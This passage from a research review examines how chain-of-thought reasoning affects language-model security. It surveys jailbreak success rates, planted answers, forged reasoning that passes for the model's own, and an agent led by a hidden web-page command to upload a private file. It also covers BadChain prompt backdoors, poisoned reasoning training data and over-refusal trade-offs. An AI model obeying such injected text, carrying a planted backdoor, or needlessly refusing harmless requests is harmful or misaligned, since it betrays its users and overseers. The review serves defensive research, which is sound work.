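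The evidence on detail is weaker. Judges compared pairs of replies and chose the more harmful and specific one. Human judges chose o1 over GPT-4o by a ratio of 1.73, but QwQ over a similar Qwen model by only 1.06. On a standard five-point harmfulness scale, o1 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o under the strongest attack (4.57 against 4.75). For zero-shot prompting, the paper's text and chart caption give opposite interpretations of the same ratio, so little can be concluded from that comparison. Shaikh and colleagues' finding that harmful replies became more detailed after reasoning independently supports the second effect. Their result for text-davinci-003 counts against the first, since asking for steps made that model comply far more often.

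### Protection varies with the attack

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with related models that do not reason. They used 35 automated probes in seven classes and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others. Each pair in this table gives the rate without reasoning first, then the rate with it.

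| Attack class | Probes | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 26.0% → 26.2% | 26.1% → 31.3% | 59.6% → 65.9% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 52.0% → 52.6% | 68.1% → 54.1% | 82.0% → 68.0% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 89.5% → 64.2% | 88.6% → 61.7% | 75.1% → 70.6% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 37.2% → 0.0% | 13.3% → 10.0% | 50.0% → 1.1% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 59.2% → 55.2% | 55.4% → 62.1% | 33.7% → 42.3% |
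| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |
| Text appended to a request | 1 | 0.0% → 47.4% | 0.0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0.0% |

Across the three families, reasoning models averaged about 30 points better on web scripts and 32 points worse on the automated search. The 32-point figure comes from a single probe, and the Llama pair changed in the opposite direction.

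The overall advantage of three points depends on the mix of probes, almost half of which are role-play jailbreaks. If each of the seven classes counted equally, the average success rates would be about 44% without reasoning and 45% with it. The paired models also differ in more than reasoning. The Qwen pair is a coding model and a general one, and the Llama pair is a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The study is good evidence that success rates change greatly with the type of attack, but it can't show whether reasoning helps overall.

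Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably make it safer. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that greater reasoning effort protected OpenAI's models against one type of attack, but protected several other frontier models only inconsistently or made them more vulnerable. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that long stretches of unrelated reasoning can weaken refusals.

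Reasoning models have mostly done well in separate tests of pressure over several turns. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it with eight more messages in random order. In some they only expressed doubt, and in others they suggested a wrong answer, insulted the model or appealed to experts or majority opinion. They weighted early rounds so heavily that failing in one round lowered the score more than failing in all the later ones.

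Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the baseline without reasoning, though the differences were small to moderate. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the best initial accuracy (95%) but averaged only 86% under pressure on the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. Wrong suggestions were the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while claims of expertise were generally the least effective. Because all nine models are newer than GPT-4o, their stability may come partly from improvements other than reasoning.

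Li and colleagues also tried a defence that adds the model's confidence scores to the conversation, so it can give more weight to answers it was sure of. In GPT-5.1, random scores worked slightly better than real ones. The models' confidence clustered around 93% and was almost unrelated to whether they were right. The researchers attribute this to long justifications making a model surer of any answer. The experiment measured how well models keep correct answers, which may not predict how well they keep refusals.

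### The net effect on refusals

A model can become safer on harmful requests by refusing more of everything, so a study has to include harmless requests to measure the net effect. Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off.

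Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same majority result with and without thinking, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where thinking did change the result, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models became more likely to comply with both, which reduced needless refusals but increased harmful compliance, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both, which had the opposite effect.

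One explanation is that the outcome is largely set before the chain begins. A probe on the model's activations at the first thinking token predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Because a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information, Ri and colleagues also cut chains off early and sampled several final replies from each. Once the model had written 20% of its chain, the replies nearly always agreed with one another.

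They then looked for chains that changed direction, such as from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of chains did so, and 71% to 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the final reply. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the reply in the same direction as the text, so these models do genuinely deliberate about safety, but rarely.

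Adding safety reminders to the chain did not solve the problem. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, one such method cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. Most training methods that teach safety reasoning also reduced harmful compliance while increasing refusals of harmless requests.

Larger commercial models may behave differently. In a test on 1,000 harmful prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that the reasoning of most frontier models rarely became harmful. When it did, the final answer was seldom safe, which also matters if an attacker can put forged reasoning into the input. Switching off a model's built-in thinking does not necessarily remove the risk, because a zero-shot request for steps can make the model reason in its ordinary reply. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) uses the request for this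 purpose.

Leading models now handle undisguised harmful questions like those from 2022 well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests, with one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, gives the older Opus 4.5 a score of 99.78% on such requests. That model refused 0.23% of harmless requests, and more when extended thinking was on. Developers will therefore learn little about these models from openly harmful questions. Disguised and multi-turn requests are more informative, provided the test also includes harmless requests.

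## Planted answers and forged reasoning in the model's input

An attacker may plant a single wrong answer in a model's input, or a long passage that imitates the model's own reasoning. Researchers have tested both, as well as the effect of writing part of the model's reasoning trace directly.

### An answer before the steps

*Preemptive Answer "Attacks" on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, Qi and Xu, 2024) studied models that already had an answer in their context when they began to reason. This preemptive answer appears alongside the prompt in both factors of the earlier equation, so it can affect the final answer both directly and through the reasoning steps.

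The researchers supplied the preemptive answer in two ways. In the first, which involved no attacker, they told the model to answer before explaining, as many worked solutions on the web do. In the second, they placed a message stating a wrong answer after the user's question, as if an attacker had added it. For multiple-choice questions they picked a wrong option at random, for yes-or-no questions they reversed the correct answer, and for the rest they had a language model make up a wrong answer.

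The experiments tested the November 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The few-shot prompts had three demonstrations. Each figure in the table is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The first figure in each cell is for the model answering first, and the second is for the planted wrong answer.

| Dataset | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, few-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot |
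|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% / 19% | 33% / 15% | 7% / 12% | 11% / 12% |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 46% / 50% | 45% / 59% | 18% / 12% | 20% / 10% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 48% / 43% | 45% / 31% | 19% / 33% | 21% / 21% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 25% / 56% | 30% / 63% | 24% / 29% | 16% / 36% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14% / 62% | 29% / 34% | 9% / 17% | 6% / 26% |
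| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 56% / 49% | 13% / 57% | 12% / 14% | 14% / 23% |

Few-shot demonstrations did not consistently protect the models against a planted answer. Averaged over the six datasets, the planted answer overturned 46% of ChatGPT's correct answers with zero-shot prompting and 43% with few-shot. For GPT-4, the averages were 19% and 22%. The demonstrations showed how to solve each kind of problem, but none included a wrong answer to disregard. Voting over ten chains reduced the effect of the planted answer in most cases.

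On mathematics, answering first did about as much harm as the planted answer. Without reasoning steps, the models often got these problems wrong, and their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. On CommonsenseQA, the models' immediate answers were about as accurate as their reasoned ones, so answering first usually did little harm.

Some chains changed to fit the answer that came before them. In one example, the model gave 9,704 as the answer to a sum, correctly worked it out as 9,705, then subtracted 1 for no reason and declared its first answer right. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of reversal as relatively common.

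Some of the smaller rates may not reflect real damage, because Xu and colleagues compared altered prompts with the originals, and any change to a prompt can flip some answers. When ChatGPT answered CommonsenseQA questions before reasoning, under zero-shot prompting, 14% of its correct answers became wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 64.9%. For StrategyQA, where the rate was 56%, accuracy fell to 37.4%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions and suggests a formatting problem. The planted answers had clearer effects. For example, they roughly halved ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy on HotpotQA, from 52.1% to 26.5%.

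The planted message was also about as simple as an injection can be. Combining it with a more advanced injection technique raised the average success rate from 46% to 60% against zero-shot ChatGPT, and from 22% to 38% against few-shot GPT-4. These models are now old, but Li and colleagues' tests of wrong suggestions showed that the weakness persists in newer reasoning models.

### Why checking the work only partly helped

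Xu and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatGPT. In problem restatement, the model follows an instruction in the user's prompt to repeat the question before reasoning. In self-reflection, after the model finishes reasoning, it receives a new prompt containing the question and its own steps, presented as a student's work. The model judges whether the solution is correct and, if not, solves the problem again.

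With zero-shot prompting, restatement lowered the planted answer's average success rate from 46% to 42%, and self-reflection lowered it to 36%. With few-shot prompting, the rate fell from 43% to 34% with restatement and to 31% with self-reflection. Restatement refocuses the model on the question, but the wrong answer stays in the context and can still affect every later step.

Self-reflection can fail in two ways, because the model may miss the error or may notice it and still not find the right answer. The researchers separated these cases using questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. Here are the zero-shot results:

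| Dataset | Error not noticed | Noticed but not corrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| MathQA | 7% | 52% | 41% |
| MATH | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | 42% | 15% | 44% |
| CommonsenseQA | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| StrategyQA | 90% | 6% | 4% |

On mathematics problems, where a false step conflicts with the numbers around it, ChatGPT usually noticed that something was wrong. But its second attempt often failed too, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the flawed steps, still in the prompt, misled it again. Retrying from the question alone would leave those steps out, provided the program could separate the question from the attacker's message.

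On StrategyQA the check almost never found the error. A model can often write a plausible argument for either "yes" or "no", and a reviewer who reads only that argument has little to test it against. Few-shot prompting gave almost the same result, missing 91% of errors. The experiment included only wrong solutions, so it doesn't measure how often the check would reject correct ones.

### Unhelpful thoughts inside the trace

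In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning trace themselves, whereas a planted answer sits outside the reasoning. They left the trace open so the model could change course. Their main tests used five open-weight models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming.

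They compared four kinds of inserted thought:

- Uninformative thoughts were rambling passages, assembled by hand, that said nothing about the problem.
- Irrelevant thoughts came from a model solving a completely different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts solved a slightly altered version of the question, with a different answer.
- Incorrect thoughts addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer. The researchers took them from a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters.

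When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether a thought was helpful, most of them recognized the first three kinds, and the larger ones did better. The large models were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts. Incorrect thoughts were much harder to spot, and the models were better at solving the questions themselves than at judging someone else's solution.

Models could recognize a bad thought and still fail to recover from it. Without interference, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. All four kinds of insertion lowered this, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered accuracy the most.

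Larger models were worse at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 successful and 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of the failures, it kept working on the irrelevant problem. It rechecked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but only the steps within the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it detected that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it solved the problem in its final reply without using the trace, and in 5 it got the answer by chance.

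Telling the models to look for mistakes changed almost nothing. Ending the inserted text with a sentence of doubt helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but to at most about half its normal level.

This seems to conflict with von Recum and colleagues' finding that reasoning models usually recover from corrupted steps. The results probably differ because von Recum and colleagues placed the error after some of the model's own sound work, while Yang and colleagues began the trace with the inserted thought, which often contained a complete solution to the wrong problem.

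Yang and colleagues then tested whether models would comply with harmful requests, using 200 requests for dangerous knowledge and ten handwritten jailbreaks. In one version, the user asked a harmless question and the researchers inserted the harmful request and jailbreak into the model's reasoning trace. In the other, both were in the user's message. The smallest model in each of the three families resisted the inserted thoughts best. But when the attack was in the user's message, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones.

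This difference may arise because developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users, and requests in the reasoning trace look quite unlike those. Whatever the cause, a model that does well against hostile users may still fail to resist hostile text in its reasoning.

Few attackers can write directly in the trace, but Yang and colleagues point out that tool output can bring outside text into the middle of the process. That text is normally labeled with its source, and the protection depends on whether the model uses the label.

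### Text that passes for the model's own reasoning

A model receives its input as one stream of tokens. The application's software divides this stream with role tags, which mark each part as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its replies or a tool. The model should follow a user's instructions, use tool output only as information, and rely on its own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that models judge where text came from largely by how it sounds.

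To measure this, they built role probes. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be misleading, because text tagged as reasoning also reads like reasoning. So they took 250 passages of ordinary web text per model and wrapped identical copies of each one in the five kinds of tag, leaving only the tag for the probe to learn. They also added filler to some copies so that a passage's position would not give its tag away.

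For each token t, the probe takes the model's internal activations hₜ and assigns a probability to each role k:

$$\Pr(k \mid \mathbf{h}_t) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}_t + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}_t + b_j)}$$

Training sets the weights **w** and b for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness" and that of the user role "Userness". These are called the reasoning score and the user score here. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and on real conversations, which were not in its training data.

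They then ran the probe on a conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85%, while the user's messages scored 3%. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they tagged the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85%, with a user score of only 2%.

A probe trained only to detect the effect of tags was therefore responding to writing style. This means style and tags have a similar effect inside the model, and style had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. The same was true of users' messages in 200 conversations across four open-weight models. When the researchers tagged these messages as tool output, the user scores stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool scores stayed below 20%.

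Ye and colleagues used this weakness in an attack they call CoT Forgery. For each of 313 harmful requests, they had a language model write a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that some invented policy allowed the request. They added the passage to the user's message and sent it once, without refining it. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two GPT-OSS models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models.

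The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their argument. Forgeries that justified compliance by something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When a language model reworded the forgeries in plainer language but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the rewording lowered the forgeries' average reasoning score from 79% to 29%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

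Before the model wrote anything, the score also predicted which attacks would work. Over 626 attempts, with and without the imitated style, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

Forged reasoning also worked when it was placed in a web page. Ye and colleagues asked an agent (a model that can use tools) to summarize a page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on GPT-OSS-20B, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

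### Whether role confusion is the cause

These results show that imitating reasoning makes an attack work, but they don't prove that the quantity the probe measures is the reason. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, raised this objection on the forum LessWrong after repeating the main experiments on GPT-OSS-20B and getting results in the same direction. Mogford then tried to distinguish between two explanations. The style might make the model mistake the text for its own reasoning and therefore comply, or it might cause compliance in some other way and also raise the probe's score.

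Mogford first shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction, leaving the text unchanged. This hardly affected success rates, but neither did a shift along a direction built specifically to change compliance, so the method was probably too weak to give a conclusive result. Replacing the activations of a styled forgery with those of its reworded version cut success from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size had a similar effect, so this experiment could not show that role confusion was the cause.

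Mogford leans towards the second explanation because of two other findings. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the role probes measure. Among forgeries of the same style, the probe's score no longer predicted which would succeed. The tests used only 16 harmful questions and one model, and Mogford considers the matter unresolved.

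Charles Ye replied that the probes measure role confusion but don't control it, and agreed that rewording a forgery changes many things at once. Ye considers the evidence better in another of the paper's experiments, which kept the hidden command the same and changed only the text around it, for example by claiming that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest.

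Ye and colleagues' argument holds only if the surrounding text affects compliance solely by changing the role the model perceives. But the text might also make the command more convincing or easier to notice in a long page. Ye and colleagues found that the user score still predicted success after they accounted for the role the text claimed, which weakens this objection but does not remove it. The case for role confusion is therefore stronger for hidden commands than for forged reasoning.

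Later experiments also show that tags matter more than the original paper suggests. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) hid malicious tasks in a business document that an agent had to summarize. They wrote each task as an ordinary instruction, in the style of the agent's own reasoning, or in the style of another model's reasoning. They tested each version with and without the tags that some models use to enclose their thoughts.

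The ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs. Against MiniMax-M2.5, text in the model's own style with the markers succeeded in 42% of runs on one task and 50% on the other, compared with 8% and 10% without the markers. GLM-5.2 was harder to attack, with a highest success rate of 16%. In about 70% of the MiniMax runs that used both the model's own style and the markers, the final reply did not mention the suspicious text, so a user would often have had no warning.

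The comparison of styles does not fully isolate the effect of style. Illendula and colleagues took the imitation text from traces in which the model had carried out the same task, so the text contained the model's plan as well as its style. A model may follow its own plan more readily.

### Removing the style as a defence

Ye and colleagues reworded the text to find the cause, but the fall from 61% to 10% suggests that rewording could also be a defence. Another model would reword all untrusted text before the main model reads it. Several things would make this less effective in practice than in the experiment.

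In the experiment, the same language model wrote the forgery and reworded it, with instructions specifying what to change. A real filter would have to process every message and document without knowing which ones were hostile. Rewording could damage text whose exact wording matters, such as code, contracts or quotations. The rewording model would also have to read the untrusted text, which could contain an attack on it. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for forgeries that survive rewording, as 10% did in the experiment.

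Rewording also protects less against ordinary hidden commands. Ye and colleagues did not use it in their experiment on those commands because users have no single style to remove. A plain statement that the command came from the user alone raised the command's user score, and a faithful rewording would keep that statement.

Removing the thinking markers is simpler but unreliable. In a separate experiment, Illendula and colleagues tried to make three models reveal customer records they had instructions to protect. Without markers, the leak rate fell from 13.4% to 3.8% in GLM-5.3-Flash, but it stayed at 11% to 12% in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In GLM-5.3-Flash and the third model, a larger share of the remaining leaks appeared only in the reasoning, where a filter on the final answer would miss them.

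Another option is to detect suspicious text and leave everything else alone. Illendula and colleagues suggest a classifier for text that resembles the deployed model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest comparing each passage's true role with the role a probe assigns to it, which requires access to the model's activations. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who both work for the security company Operant AI, tested an adapted role probe on two open-weight models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs for each.

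The adapted probe scored an AUC of 0.71 on one model and 0.77 on the other, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On injections that had succeeded, it scored 0.82 and 0.80, while a method that measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's task scored 0.95 and 0.89. However, Gupta and Tembey measured how much the injected text resembled a system prompt, which may not be the best test for text that imitates reasoning or users.

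Detectors of this kind also raise false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested a standard probe on Qwen3-8B in applications that were not in its training data. The probe flagged 87% of harmless passages that looked like attacks. Adding such passages to the training data reduced this to 6%, but it also reduced the share of attacks written in plain text that the probe caught, from 91% to 81%.

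Better training might help models identify more reliably where text comes from. The role confusion paper showed that the models it tested do this badly, but it leaves open whether different training or design could fix the problem. Willison (2026) went further than this evidence in reading the paper as confirmation that models cannot do it. A reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog doubted that any fix could be complete, since people also fall for messages that appear to come from someone they trust.

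In a later account of their work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), Ye and colleagues report that the leading commercial models now mostly resist forged reasoning. The models seem to do this by treating reasoning that doesn't sound like their own as suspect, so they are still judging by style. Ye and colleagues consider this a safety problem in itself, because the models are learning to treat their own reasoning as untrustworthy.

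None of these defences is complete, so an application also needs to limit what a manipulated model can do. Illendula and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments and checking each action they take. Such checks can flag an agent that opens an unexpected network connection while summarizing a document, even if its final reply looks normal.

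## Poisoned worked examples, in prompts and in training data

In few-shot prompting the model imitates the demonstrations, so an attacker who can alter them can insert an extra step for the model to copy. Developers also train reasoning models on worked solutions, often from public datasets, which gives attackers a second place to plant bad examples.

### An extra step in the demonstrations

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds a backdoor entirely inside the prompt. The attacker, who could be a company that writes prompts for others or someone who intercepts messages on their way to the model, can edit the prompt but has no access to the model's parameters or training data. The attacker wants to change the answers to questions that contain a chosen trigger and no others, so a developer who tests the prompt on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

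A normal demonstration has a question q, steps x₁ to x_M and an answer a. The attacker adds the trigger t to the question, one more step x* after the correct ones, and a new answer ã that follows from that step:

$$[q, x_1, \ldots, x_M, a] \;\rightarrow\; [q + t, x_1, \ldots, x_M, x^*, \tilde{a}]$$

The trigger was either a short string of symbols or a phrase of rare words. On arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplied the correct answer by 2.1. Given the apple problem with the trigger attached, a misled model would correctly reach 9 and then multiply it to get 18.9. On multiple-choice questions, the extra step moved the answer to the next letter, and on yes-or-no questions, it reversed the answer.

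Xiang and colleagues tested the attack on four models and six benchmarks. Their main success rate measures how often the model carried out the extra step, even if its earlier reasoning was wrong. A second rate counts only replies with the exact answer the attacker wanted, which usually requires the model to solve the problem first. The main rate averaged 77% for Llama 2, 85% for GPT-3.5, 87% for PaLM 2 and 97% for GPT-4 across both kinds of trigger, with and without majority voting. This table gives averages over the six benchmarks for the symbol trigger with ordinary few-shot prompting.

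| Model | Accuracy with clean demonstrations | Extra step carried out | Exact answer the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56% | 72% | 35% |
| PaLM 2 | 62% | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 94% | 80% |

An attacker can make a weak model give wrong answers but usually can't control what those answers are. With the rare-phrase trigger on MATH, Llama 2 carried out the attacker's extra step 89% of the time but gave the attacker's intended answer only 7% of the time.

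The poisoned demonstrations lowered GPT-4's average accuracy by only about one point on questions without the trigger. Llama 2 was less able to distinguish questions with the trigger from those without it. With the rare-phrase demonstrations, its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K questions fell from 50% to 31%, which a developer would probably notice.

### Why the step matters more than the answer

An earlier attack added a trigger to the demonstrations and changed their answers but not their steps. When Xiang and colleagues tried it on the same benchmarks, its success rate never exceeded 18.3%. Such a demonstration contradicts itself, because its steps lead to 9 but its answer is 18.9. A model that imitates the steps will also reach 9, and nothing in its chain leads from there to 18.9. The extra step adds the missing reasoning to the model's chain, and the answer then follows from the chain in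 the normal way.

The comparison is less clear for yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer is also the attacker's answer. The older attack's main success rate on StrategyQA was 0%. But when the demonstrations changed only the answers and left the steps unaltered, PaLM 2 gave the reversed answer 42% of the time, against an ordinary error rate of 23%, so changing the answers alone had some effect.

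Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase. It usually linked the phrase to the multiplication when the demonstrations included the extra step, but when only the answers had been changed, it replied that the phrase did not seem to have a significant role. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but these explanations fit the success rates.

They attribute the attack's high success rate on GPT-4 to stronger reasoners being better at working out an unstated rule from a few examples. Four models are too few to establish this, and PaLM 2 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but easier to mislead.

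Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from a wrong step in their chain. The extra step in BadChain is probably harder to reject because it doesn't conflict with anything before it. The sum is right, and the demonstrations present the multiplication as part of the task, so a model that follows them is using the examples as few-shot prompting is meant to work.

The attack depends on details that not every attacker controls. Moving the trigger from the end of the question to the middle cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K from 97% to 6%, though it stayed above 90% on the commonsense and letter-joining tasks. An attacker who intercepts every message can put the trigger in the best place, but one who only supplies a prompt template has to rely on users' questions containing it.

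### Shuffling the steps

Xiang and colleagues tried two defences that break the link between the extra step and the changed answer. One shuffles the steps of each demonstration, and the other shuffles all the words in the steps. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with the symbol trigger. The researchers also ran a separate test with clean demonstrations to measure how much each defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

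| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence / steps shuffled / words shuffled | Accuracy: no defence / steps shuffled / words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% / 37.7% / 0.4% | 91.2% / 83.6% / 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% / 26.0% / 0.0% | 71.5% / 60.6% / 48.6% |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 95.6% / 37.8% / 0.8% | 91.4% / 84.5% / 55.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 99.6% / 63.4% / 5.3% | 86.2% / 86.4% / 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% / 48.7% / 0.7% | 82.8% / 81.1% / 79.0% |
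| Joining last letters | 92.6% / 75.6% / 20.9% | 97.0% / 83.3% / 61.8% |

On mathematics, scrambling the words in the reasoning steps stops the attack but also ruins the model's accuracy. On the two commonsense benchmarks, it nearly stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by only about four points. But a model that does almost as well with scrambled steps hardly needs the steps, so the developer could instead remove demonstrations that come from an untrusted source.

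For reasoning models in general, removing the demonstrations may be better than shuffling their words. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) repeated the shuffling on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. It cut the attack's success on GSM8K from 86.7% to 2.2%, but accuracy also fell from 93.9% to 31.6%. GPT-OSS-20B writes a chain of thought without being shown how, so it would probably do much better with no demonstrations than with scrambled ones.

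### The attack on newer models

BadChain still works on models released since the original study. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the symbol trigger against four open-weight models on five benchmarks. On average, the attack succeeded 59% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 90% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Against Qwen3, it averaged 73% with 8 billion parameters and 81% with 32 billion. On CommonsenseQA, however, it succeeded more often against the smaller Qwen3 (95%) than the larger one (57%).

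Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Purity* that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B was more accurate on all four benchmarks than a reasoning model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but much easier to manipulate. The attack succeeded against Qwen3 63% of the time on GSM8K and 90% on StrategyQA, compared with 29% and 39% for the DeepSeek model.

Truong and Le found no such pattern. Their success rates were 82% for GPT-OSS-20B, 87% for Qwen3-14B and 84% for the much weaker Llama 2. Greater ability may help a model learn the hidden rule, but these results suggest it does not determine how easily the model is misled. All the models in these three studies have open weights, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

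### Mistakes that nobody planted

Demonstrations can also contain bad steps by accident, especially if a developer collects them from users or has a model write them. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured the damage by inserting bad steps into three demonstrations while leaving the questions and answers correct. Some of these steps were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the Earth's oceans in the middle of a sum, and others were relevant but false.

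The irrelevant thoughts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8 percentage points, and the false ones by 2.2 to 40.4 points. Both drops were largest for addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The model got 46.4% of these sums right with clean demonstrations, 26.6% when irrelevant thoughts were most frequent, and 6.0% when false thoughts were most frequent. GPT-3.5 probably relied on the demonstrations for the rules of this unfamiliar arithmetic, so errors in them did more harm than they would on a familiar task.

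Accidental errors lower accuracy on every question, so a developer can find them by testing the prompt. Ordinary tests miss BadChain because it affects only questions with the trigger. Checking the demonstrations' answers against a key would expose BadChain's altered answers, but not the noise that Zhou, Tao and colleagues added, because they left every answer correct.

Asking the model to correct itself did not overcome the noise. On base-9 addition with irrelevant thoughts, one self-correction method reduced average accuracy from 32% to 15%. Zhou, Tao and colleagues instead gave the model one demonstration they knew to be clean. The model rewrote each noisy demonstration after comparing it with the clean one. The program then selected among the rewritten versions, sampled several reasoning chains and took a vote. This method raised accuracy by 17.8% on average, but it requires the developer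 to have at least one trustworthy example of the task.

### Poisoned reasoning in training data

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Many use public collections of questions, reasoning traces and answers. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) reports about 76,000 monthly downloads of one such collection, OpenThoughts-114k. An attacker can upload a poisoned collection, or a model already trained on one, and wait for others to use it.

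The most direct method follows BadChain and puts a trigger, a malicious step and a wrong answer in each poisoned example. Truong and Le trained three models on such data, and the models wrote the malicious step 84% to 99% of the time when the trigger appeared. But a wrong answer in a training example is easy to catch if the correct answer is known. The poisoning also cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K questions from 94% to 74%.

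In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid detection by altering only the reasoning in their poisoned examples, leaving every question and answer correct. Each reasoning trace switched partway through to solving another problem, described as equivalent to the original. The attack needed no separate trigger, because the problem itself set off the diversion.

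They also spread the poison over several examples. One linked the first problem to a second, another linked the second to a third, and another linked the third to a fourth, so no single example connected the first problem to the fourth. In the main experiment, the first problem asked for the last three digits of a factorial, and the others asked for the last three digits of products of different number sequences.

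The researchers mixed these examples into a set of 1,000 clean ones, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set, and tested it on 400 questions. When poisoned examples made up 17.4% of the training data, the highest share tested, the model's chain of thought ended on the wrong problem in 63.75% of cases, but its final answer addressed the wrong problem in only 14%. On longer routes, only 3% of the chains that began with the first problem ended on the third, and none reached the fourth.

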